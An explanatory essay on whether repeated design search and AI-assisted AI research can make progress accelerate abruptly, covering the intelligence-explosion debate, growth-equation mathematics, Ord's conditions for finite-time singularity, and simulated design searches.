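# Whether iterated design search can produce sudden-looking acceleration in AI progress

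## What the claim says and what evidence would count

Design search is repeated trial and error over possible designs, in which each round starts from the best results so far. A baker who wants a better sourdough might bake six loaves with one thing changed in each (more water, a hotter oven, another flour), keep the recipe for the best loaf, and try six changes to that recipe the following week. A round runs from proposing variants to adopting an improvement. Engineers design aircraft wings and computer chips in much the same way, and a computer program can run the search without a person choosing the variants.

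Usually the improved product does nothing for the search. A tastier loaf takes as long to bake as a bland one. But suppose the baker hits on a dough that rises in four hours where the old one took twelve. She can now test far more loaves in a week, and she will probably find her next improvement sooner. People who build AI systems are in something like her position, because an AI system that programs well can help to write and test its successor. The claim that design search can produce sudden-looking acceleration has three links:

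1. A round of search yields a better design.
2. The better design lowers the labour, time or computing power that the next round needs.
3. Progress speeds up as a result, and the speed-up looks abrupt to people who see only the finished products.

Few people doubt that search finds better designs. People disagree about whether those designs make further search more effective, by how much, and what an outsider would see if they did.

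### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and benchmarks

A modern AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the program does well on examples. Training models, running them and testing new ideas all use computing power, or compute. A laboratory can improve its models by using more compute or by finding better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how good the methods are by how little compute they need to reach a given level of performance. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that almost any task first takes a lot of compute and later takes less, so one can track progress by how fast the requirement falls.

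If a new training method halves the compute needed, a laboratory can do with its existing chips what previously took twice as many. It can then run more experiments, and more copies of any AI that helps with them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models from different years. The same improvement can look small or large depending on how it is measured. A model that goes from 90% to 95% gains only five percentage points but halves its errors.

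### Acceleration can look like a jump

Improvement means only that a later design is better than an earlier one. Acceleration means that the rate of progress rises, which can happen smoothly. A discontinuity is a single step with far more progress than expected for that period from the earlier trend.

A standard way to measure the size of a discontinuity is to count how many years early a result arrived. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses this method and gives a worked example. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. It now stands at 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

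An invented series starts at 100 and grows by 2% in the first month, 4% in the second, 6% in the third and so on. It accelerates without any jump. The outsider sees only every fifth value.

| Months | Monthly growth | Level after each month | What the outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2% to 10% | 102, 106, 112, 121, 134 | 134 |
| 6–10 | 12% to 20% | 150, 171, 198, 233, 280 | 280 |
| 11–15 | 22% to 30% | 342, 424, 534, 684, 889 | 889 |
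| 16–20 | 32% to 40% | 1,173, 1,572, 2,138, 2,950, 4,130 | 4,130 |

The outsider's last two readings, taken five months apart, are 889 and 4,130. That is a gain of 3,241, compared with about 608 in the previous five months. At the old rate, this gain would have taken nearly 27 months, so by the AI Impacts method the result came about 22 months early. An insider who checks the same series every month finds that the month 20 result came less than half a month early.

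Some of the outsider's surprise also comes from the trend she assumed. If she had extrapolated a constant percentage rate instead of a constant amount, the result would have come less than two months early. The choice of trend matters in real data too. AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876 when it assumed a linear or exponential trend. It found none of more than ten years when it assumed a hyperbolic one, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising.

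Large discontinuities happen. The group examined 38 trends, picked because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. That jump came from a new physical principle, not from a loop in which better bombs helped to design better bombs. So a real discontinuity alone is not evidence for the three-link claim, and a smooth curve is not evidence against it.

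### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the feedback argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument depends on repetition, with the first system designing a second, the second a third, and so on. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term Ord also applies to cases where people still do nearly all the work and to cases where the gains soon taper off.

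Good did not say how much each machine would improve on the last. If the improvements keep shrinking, the loop could continue without producing an explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much further improvement an AI gets from using its improved abilities to improve itself.

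Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If 1,000 neutrons go through 10,000 generations, essentially none are left at a *k* of 0.999, but there are about 22 million at 1.001. A tiny design change that moves *k* from just below 1 to just above it therefore completely changes the outcome. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not been delayed, the same *k* would have doubled it every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing from analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent.

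He expects a sharp transition mainly because an AI could improve its own mind directly. People invented farming, science and computers, and each invention helped with later ones, but nobody could use them to enlarge the human brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic procedures. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so he thinks its growth should be much steeper than anything in human history. He also argues from evolution that a small change in design can bring a very large change in ability. Chimpanzees, he told Christiano, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world.

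The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, in blog posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson agrees that tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in tight loops, but he thinks such bursts usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His test case is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated video conferencing, hypertext and the first mouse the public had seen. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson judges that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He argues that good tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across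 a large community of builders and users.

Hanson later put this in statistical terms. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he asks how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it arrives in big pieces, and answers that most of it arrives in many small ones. The best locomotive at each date, for example, did not improve perfectly smoothly, but the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. Yudkowsky replied to the Engelbart case that the loop was too weak. He looks at how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next step, and a mouse does not do much for the person designing the next mouse. That seems a fair reply, though in making it he also concedes that many such loops come to nothing.

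Christiano thinks AI progress could accelerate very quickly, but he doubts that it will jump discontinuously. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling the speed again after perhaps six months, and again after three. He argued that developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. AI should then overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and the pace of progress at that moment should be close to the pace people were already setting. He asked why AI would overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds.

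Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work this way, pointing to the gap between 0.999 and 1.001, and that the mediocre stage might come only a month before the great one. So the disagreement is largely about how long the mediocre stage lasts. Ord's examples of AI helping with AI research run from 2016, when researchers used it to find better ways of training neural networks, to 2026, when it was writing code for new AI systems and running experiments on them. A decade of partial help fits Christiano's picture better, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who never denied that there would be precursors and whose threshold could still lie ahead.

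Christiano also proposed a test, recorded by AI Impacts, under which progress counts as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even steady growth in AI could come close to failing this test. In a discussion under the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, he supposed that AI does the same work as people and that its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output starts at a little over 1, world output in successive years is about 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. AI's growth rate never changes, but total output changes little for three years and soon afterwards doubles in a single year. Christiano put the chance that progress would fail his test at 40–50%, up from 30% when he proposed it, with most of that in scenarios near the borderline.

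### The objection that ideas get harder to find

All of this assumes that the next improvement is about as easy to find as the last, but later improvements often take more trials because searchers find the easy ones first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort has risen substantially while progress per researcher has dropped sharply.

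Yudkowsky describes how this could stop an intelligence explosion, in a scenario he calls the "fizzle". Suppose that effort *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*). An AI that puts in 1,000 units of effort gains about 6.908. If it adds that gain to its effort and tries again, it gets log(1,006.908), or about 6.915. The next attempt raises the gain by less than a thousandth of a unit, so the AI gains almost nothing by reinvesting its improvements.

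The claim therefore depends on whether trials get faster more quickly than improvements get harder to find. Suppose a better design makes every trial twice as fast. If the next improvement takes three times as many trials as the last, the round takes 50% longer, and the search slows down even though each trial is faster. If it takes one and a half times as many, the round is 25% shorter. No general principle settles which case applies, so it has to be measured for particular searches, and the answer may well differ between a chip, a bacterium and a language model.

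### Three questions for each case

Showing whether one round of search reduced the labour, time or compute needed for the next requires a record of what successive rounds used. Better products are not enough evidence, because Engelbart's team had them and, by Hanson's account, they did little to speed up its work.

It is hard to show that iterated design search caused progress to speed up, because more money, staff or chips can speed up progress without any feedback from the design. Increases in these inputs can also hide a slowdown. Bloom and colleagues explain steady exponential growth as the product of fast-rising research effort and falling research productivity, so a steady trend may hide two large changes that cancel out. The best evidence comes from holding the other inputs fixed, as a controlled experiment can. Where that isn't possible, researchers have to estimate how much those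 inputs contributed and subtract it.

Judging whether progress looked abrupt from outside requires a public series long enough to have a trend, on a scale chosen before the surprising result. The developer's internal series also helps a great deal, since a company that tests a model every month and releases one in five will show the public the right-hand column of the table above.

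## The mathematics of shortening design cycles

Most mathematical models of a self-improving design loop start from one equation. Let *A* stand for the capability of the best current design, on some numerical scale. Then

rate of progress in *A* = *k* × *A*ᵖ

The constant *k* sets the pace, and the power *p* sets how much existing capability helps with further progress. If *p* is 0, it doesn't help, and *A* rises in a straight line. If *p* is 1, a design that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if *p* is 2, it improves four times as fast.

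In the table below, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year, so all four versions initially grow at 10% a year.

| Years | *p* = 0 | *p* = ½ | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The difference comes from the doubling times. With *p* at ½, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the next 11.7 and the one after that 16.6. With *p* at 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years, which is exponential growth. With *p* at 2, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising. Ord calls growth singular if it reaches infinity at a finite date.

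Hardly anyone expects infinite capability, and some economists have ruled out explosive equations for the growth of knowledge because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, objects that a model doesn't have to hold forever to describe the near future well. He compares explosive models with theories of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities. Physicists take the infinities as signs of where the theory stops applying and keep using it everywhere else.

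*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that *A* reaches infinity in finite time for any power *p* above 1, though the date gets later as *p* approaches 1. With *p* at 1.1 and the table's other settings, *A* reaches infinity after 100 years. At year 10, *A* is only 2.87, which would be hard to tell from the exponential's 2.72 in real data.

A standard economic model gives some idea of what *p* depends on. In this model, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2 to the power λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some work. Each doubling of *A* also divides the percentage growth that a given staff can achieve by 2 to the power β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers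 the chips can run, and *p* equals 1 + λ − β. So *p* is above 1 if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. Researchers usually estimate the ratio of λ to β, called the returns to research or *r*, which is above 1 exactly when *p* is.

In the power equation, all super-exponential growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the equation. If the rate of progress is *A* × log(*A*) instead, successive doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The doublings keep getting shorter, but the sum of that series has no limit, so *A* never reaches infinity in a finite time. It grows as an exponential of an exponential. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total, because they learn a little from one another. Ord concedes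 that such cases occupy only a narrow zone as long as progress is continuous.

### Progress in discrete rounds

The growth equation assumes that every gain, however small, immediately contributes to further progress. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives a continuous model of this kind from a round-by-round one by letting the time between updates shrink to zero. The approximation is good when the rounds are short. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough to ignore. But a round of AI development can take months or years, and Ord argues that the approximation then gives the wrong answer.

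With *p* = 2 again, *k* at 1 per year and *A* starting at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If the system instead makes the same calculation only once a year, when a new version is ready, *A* is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and 3,263,442 after five. This growth is very fast, but *A* is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds have happened and each has added a finite amount.

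Ord borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations and epidemics. Here it means the time one round of the feedback loop takes, from an improved system to the successor it helped to make. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. It also has to shrink fast enough. Ord's Singularity Theorem states that growth in rounds is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

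1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can finish a race with infinitely many ever-shorter stretches. He calls the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition.

The proof has three cases. If the lengths of the rounds have no finite total, only finitely many rounds are complete on any given date, and their finite gains have a finite sum. If the gains have a finite total, *A* can never exceed it. If the lengths have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and *A* passes every finite level before that date.

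A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met. Suppose that the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, and that each round multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. Starting from 1, *A* grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, about two years and a month from the start, it has 620 digits. Yet there is no singularity, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds would take infinitely long. Now suppose that each round takes half as long as the one before and adds half as much to *A*. If the first round takes six months and adds half a unit, infinitely many rounds fit into one year, but *A* gains only one unit.

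Another of Ord's examples barely meets both conditions. The *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n* to *A*. All the rounds fit into about 100.6 years, so the growth is singular. But *A* gains only about 69 units in the first 50 years and about 516 in the first 100, and the rest of the growth comes in the last seven months. Over the next decade, the process with the 620 digits is more worrying, although it isn't singular. The theorem classifies processes by what happens in the limit, so it is a poor guide to which is more dangerous.

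### An example with a 12-month first round

Suppose each design round improves a system by 10% and takes 90% as long as the one before. If the first round takes 12 months, the second takes 10.8 and the third about 9.7. An infinite number of rounds would take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 120 months in total. Because the gains compound with each round, the system's performance would grow without limit as month 120 approached, which is called a finite-time singularity.

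Six rounds finish in the first 60 months and fifteen more by month 108, six of them in the ninth year alone. No round improves the system by more than 10%, so all of the acceleration comes from shorter rounds. Someone who saw only the curve could fit the growth equation to it with a *p* of about 2.1 and might wrongly conclude that the improvements were getting bigger.

Now suppose that no round can take less than two months, perhaps because training a new model takes that long. The system reaches this floor at about the 18th round, which ends in month 102. From then on it gains 10% every two months, which is steady exponential growth of 77% a year, compared with 10% in the first year.

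| Month | Rounds without a floor | Capability without a floor | Rounds with a floor | Capability with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 6 | 1.8 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 96 | 15 | 4.2 | 15 | 4.2 |
| 108 | 21 | 7.4 | 21 | 7.4 |
| 114 | 28 | 14.4 | 24 | 9.8 |
| 118 | 38 | 37.4 | 26 | 11.9 |
| 120 | infinitely many | infinite | 27 | 13.1 |

At month 108, a year before the infinity, the two systems have completed the same number of rounds and are equally capable. Only somebody who timed the rounds could tell them apart, since the 21st round takes about a month and a half without the floor and two months with it. Ord suggests that requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times may be good policy, and this example shows why that could help.

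### Machines that speed up their own design

The best-known model in which each round is shorter than the last concerns computer chips. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite after four years.

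The original is a little more complicated. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that society spends money at a steady rate *R* on machines that can do computer science as well as people. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The community grows at the rate *R* × *x*, since that is how much machine labour the money adds. The percentage growth of *x* is proportional to *c*, because more computer scientists make computers cheaper faster. Solomonoff set the proportion so that a community of the original size would double *x* every four years, roughly the pace he saw at the time. Together, the two assumptions give

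growth rate of *c* = 0.0866 × (*c*² − 1) + *R*

Once *c* is large, the *c*² term dominates the others, and the equation becomes the growth equation with *p* = 2. An *R* of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that *c* would then reach infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. (An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because after the early years the falling price of computing matters far more than the amount spent.

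Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations break down, and he thought the weak spot in his own was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price drops had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. His model also assumes that each further doubling of *x* takes no more research than the last, and that a better chip design lowers the price of computing immediately, without anyone having to build a factory.

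In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) asked how far such assumptions could be weakened. He began by supposing that each unit of new knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and faster chips. If computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed, speed reaches infinity in a finite time. The same happens if people keep adding knowledge at their old pace while the computers' contribution gradually overtakes theirs.

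He soon decided that a fixed factor was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. So he assumed that the speed of each computer and the number of computers each rise only in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, and growth is still singular. If total computing power instead rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

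Ord restates this result in terms of design rounds. Suppose that each generation of machines needs the same amount of machine work to design. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, its design round takes 1/*n*² as long. The sum 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + ... is about 1.64, so if the first round takes a year, all the rounds together take about 20 months. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total time grows without limit. The model is less demanding than Solomonoff's because speed doesn't have to rise exponentially for the total time to be finite, but it still requires design times that approach zero.

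### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. They vary enormously between loops. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, a better method for a model's main training run takes months, and a change to the software around a finished model can take seconds. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts the loops in a similar order, with the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, where companies have to build new factories. The very fast loops improve only a small part of the system. Ord expects that a model repeatedly rewriting the software around it would quickly run out of useful changes unless the model itself also improved.

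If the generation time has a minimum and each round brings the same percentage gain, Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases. Growth is first exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, at the pace of machines. Eventually capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

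The example with the two-month floor goes through the middle two of these phases. To add the last phase, one can reduce the percentage growth rate by the fraction of the ceiling already reached, which is the usual way to model a population that runs out of room. Growth then starts to slow early, losing a tenth of its original percentage rate by a tenth of the ceiling and half by the halfway point.

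The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists possible causes, including the physical limits of silicon chips, gaps in the training data and flaws in the first AI of the series. The economic model with λ and β can't produce a ceiling, because its growth slows but never stops as ideas get harder to find. Ord regards the lack of a ceiling as a byproduct of the equation.

A minimum generation time doesn't make the process safe either. If AI made research ten times as fast and the growth curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

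### How the choice of measure changes the curve

So far *A* has been a number on an unspecified scale, but the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, which researchers use to rate them. Elo is a logarithmic scale, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year. Its progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and both are valid measures.

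Super-exponential growth can disappear in the same way, because the logarithm of an exponential of an exponential is an ordinary exponential. Singular growth does not disappear, because if a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

This fails if one of the measures has a maximum. Suppose that an AI system's accuracy rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%, gaining one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per mistake then goes from 10 to 20 after five months, to 100 after nine, and to infinity after ten. Steady progress in accuracy therefore produces the same shape as the *p* = 2 column in the table at the start of this section.

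Ord applies this to the time horizon, a popular measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. He considers it somewhat like the time between mistakes. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's test, but the system might still be bad at creative work or at learning from a few examples. The same caution applies to algorithmic efficiency, since a system with practically unlimited computing power could still do badly at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

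People's impressions can be as misleading as any of these scales. Sandberg formalises a suggestion by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises linearly, but people hardly notice differences far below the human level and do notice small ones near it. Machines then seem to stand still for years before leaping ahead. Generation time at least avoids the problem of scale, because everyone can measure it in months.

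### Why a stretch of data cannot settle the matter

Ord warns that even on an agreed scale, returns over a finite period can't show whether growth will become singular. Both of his conditions concern the sum of an infinite series, which no finite number of terms determines. Growth can later speed up or slow down, whatever its current pace.

Rising growth rates are not a reliable sign that a system will reach infinity by some finite date. If a system grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, it will still be finite on every future date. The same is true of the invented series in the previous section, which grew by 2%, 4%, 6% and so on. If doubling *A* more than doubles the rate of progress over some range, Ord counts that as only limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at how the returns are changing and how far the generation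 time can fall.

An approaching infinity can be just as hard to see. Suppose that, in Moravec's model with both people and computers at work, human effort alone would double computer speed every two years. Nearly nine years before speed becomes infinite, computers are about 5% faster than they would have been without feedback, a difference smaller than the noise in most real measurements. With less than three years to go, they are 58% faster.

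World population is a real case. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted the growth equation to 24 population estimates spanning about 2,000 years. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best fit had a power of about 2, which implied that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the curve was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections, and Willms found that in 1994 the population was still higher than the curve predicted.

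Then birth rates dropped and the population fell below the hyperbolic curve. Sandberg dates the failure of the fit to 1970, and IBTimes UK dates it to about 1993. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data up to 2023 and still found a period of hyperbolic growth starting in about 1700, which would reach infinity in 2030 if extrapolated.

The curve could not have held until 2026 in any case. Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was* (2019) points out that even with unlimited food, a population can't do more than double every generation. People take years to grow up, and progress in farming and medicine had not brought that time anywhere near zero.

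## Simulated searches: programs, components and circuits

The growth equation takes the power *p* as given, so it can't explain why improvements would make further improvements easier in one search and not in another. Simulated searches can help explain this. The computer finds every improvement by trial and error in a space of designs that the researcher defined beforehand, and the researcher can then change the space or the search method and run the search again.

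### A program that looks for better programs

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (2020), by the blogger niplav, simulates the intelligence explosion argument literally. In it, a program searches for a better program and then becomes that program.

Each candidate program is a point on a grid, with a number for how good that program is at searching. niplav filled in the numbers with a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges, so neighbouring programs are about equally good and the best ones sit on peaks. The searcher starts at a random point. One time step goes like this:

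1. The searcher's resources, such as computer hardware, grow by 0.1%.
2. The simulation sets the searcher's intelligence to the value of its current program multiplied by its resources.
3. The searcher compares its program with the adjacent ones and moves to the best of them if that is an improvement. Programmers call this hill climbing.
4. The searcher examines every program in a cube around its position and moves to the best one.

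The cube widens as intelligence rises, so a searcher that is twice as intelligent examines roughly four times as many programs in a single time step. The model therefore assumes that better designs make search faster, rather than testing whether they do, and works out what follows. niplav admits that the rule it uses for this is fairly arbitrary.

The searcher often improves slowly for a long time and then jumps. Once it sits on the highest point within reach, it gains only the 0.1% per step from its resources. That gain slowly widens the cube until a higher peak comes within reach, and the searcher moves there in a single step. Its higher intelligence widens the cube again, which may bring another peak within reach.

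niplav ran the model once on each of 14 grids, which had between one and eight dimensions and up to 43 million points. Each run lasted 2,048 steps. Nine of the 14 runs showed discontinuities after the first step. Four of them had one, four had two and one had three. In a four-dimensional run, one jump made the searcher about 16 times as intelligent. Growth in resources alone would have needed about 2,770 steps for that, which is longer than the whole run. If the background growth stands for Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, the jump came six years early.

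Only the runs on the five smallest grids had no jumps. On the largest of these, a cube with 65 points to a side, the value of the searcher's program was 11, 79, 173 and 246 in the first four readings and then stopped rising. By the third reading the searcher could see 31 points in every direction, nearly half the width of the grid. It found its best program almost immediately, before there was a trend for a jump to break. On larger grids, some peaks stay out of reach for longer. niplav suspects that jumps come later and are bigger in larger spaces, but the run on the largest grid had two early, medium-sized jumps.

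No run could accelerate for long, because every grid has a highest point, and a searcher that reaches it goes back to growing by 0.1% per step. The grids also don't represent real programs well. niplav thinks the space of programs looks more like an infinitely branching tree. The mountain-drawing method also makes most programs decent, whereas niplav expects nearly all of them to be useless and a very few to be extremely good. Each grid was run once, on a laptop, so the nine out of 14 figure isn't an estimate of how often jumps would happen in reality. The runs do show that a steadily widening search can produce sudden steps if the better designs are far enough away.

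### Components that depend on one another

A search can also produce jumps when the searcher never improves. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of components, each with a cost. One component might be moving a box across a room, which a factory could do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. Changing a component forces changes in the components that depend on it. In each attempt, the simulation picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and its dependents. If their total cost falls, it keeps all the changes, and otherwise it rejects them all.

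In the simplest case, a technology has one component, and each attempt draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1. If the current cost is *c*, the chance that the next draw is lower is also *c*. A successful draw lands, on average, halfway between 0 and *c*, saving *c*/2, so the average saving per attempt is *c* × *c*/2. Each success roughly halves the cost, but the next success then takes about twice as many attempts. The exact average cost after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + *t*), which is 0.1 after nine attempts, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999. In the long run this is a power law, so cost falls by the same percentage every time the number of attempts doubles.

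Now suppose that three components always change together. A change succeeds only if it lowers their total cost, which at low costs requires three lucky draws at once. Halving the cost then makes success eight times as rare, compared with twice as rare when one component changes alone. If *d* components change together, cost eventually falls in proportion to *t* to the power −1/*d*, where *t* is the number of attempts. Each doubling of attempts therefore halves the cost when *d* is 1, but cuts it by about 21% when *d* is 3. The total number of components doesn't affect this long-run rate, although a technology with more of them takes longer to reach it.

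McNerney and colleagues also allow for technologies in which cheap versions of a component are rarer. If the chance of drawing a cost below *c* is proportional to *c* to the power γ, the exponent becomes −1/(γ*d*). In practice, costs often fall by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which researchers use as a rough count of attempts. The model matches that figure if γ*d* is 3, but nobody measured γ*d* beforehand, so the match is only suggestive.

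Progress becomes jerky when some components are much harder to change than others. A component can improve through any attempt that includes it, so how fast it improves depends on the smallest group it belongs to. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four components tied for slowest because each could change only along with at least one other. Their chance improvements came at different times and averaged out, so the total cost fell fairly smoothly.

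In another design, one component could change only in a group of four, while the next slowest needed a group of two. The other components got cheaper until the slowest one made up most of the cost. The total cost then barely moved for long stretches, until a rare improvement to that component cut it sharply. These drops came at random intervals, and for a while after each one the other components mattered again and progress was faster. Nothing in this process makes the search more effective, and every success makes the next one harder to find. But someone who saw only the falling cost might mistake a large drop for the start of a feedback loop.

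The model leaves out a lot, including any learning from earlier attempts and any change in the links between components. McNerney and colleagues agree that an intelligent designer should do better, and suggest engineers could speed up a technology's progress by making its parts less dependent on one another.

In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) tested whether interdependence slows progress. They collected about 100 of the most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies, which had improved by 3% to 65% a year. They counted how often the patents used six words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that often signal a conflict between parts. Aircraft patents used these words the most and CT scanner patents the least. The rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, which therefore explains about 31% of the variation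 in rates between technologies.

This is decent support for a link, though the measure is crude. In the patents that Basnet and Magee checked by hand, the word "failure" referred to a conflict between parts only 72% of the time. They also did not test the prediction about staircases. Physics may explain some of the differences. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts from one another, while the parts of a high-power machine have to match.

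### Circuits built from earlier circuits

In both of these models, a good design is useless as a part of another design. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) simulates a search that can reuse the designs it finds. These designs are logic circuits, which turn true-or-false inputs into true-or-false outputs. The search usually starts with a single part, the NAND gate, whose output is false only if both inputs are true.

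Arthur and Polak also gave the program a list of goals, ranging from simple logical operations to adders, which add two binary numbers of up to eight digits. At each step the program wires together between two and 12 components at random and tests the result. If the new circuit comes closer to a goal than any existing circuit, or does the same job with fewer parts, the program keeps it and can use it as a single component in later circuits.

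Within 250,000 steps, the program had produced circuits that add four-digit numbers, compare three-digit ones and check whether two four-digit numbers are equal, though not all in the same run. When Arthur and Polak cut the list to goals useful for building adders and introduced the harder ones gradually, an eight-digit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. With the general list, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to produce even a four-digit adder.

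An eight-digit binary adder has 16 inputs and nine outputs. Only one of the more than 10^177,554 functions with those numbers of inputs and outputs adds correctly, though the odds of finding it by chance are better than that count implies, because random wiring produces simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Removing an intermediate circuit from the list of goals gives a better measure of how much such circuits matter. One of them, the full adder, adds two binary digits and a carry, and several can be chained together to add longer numbers. When Arthur and Polak removed it, the program did not find even a two-digit adder in a million steps.

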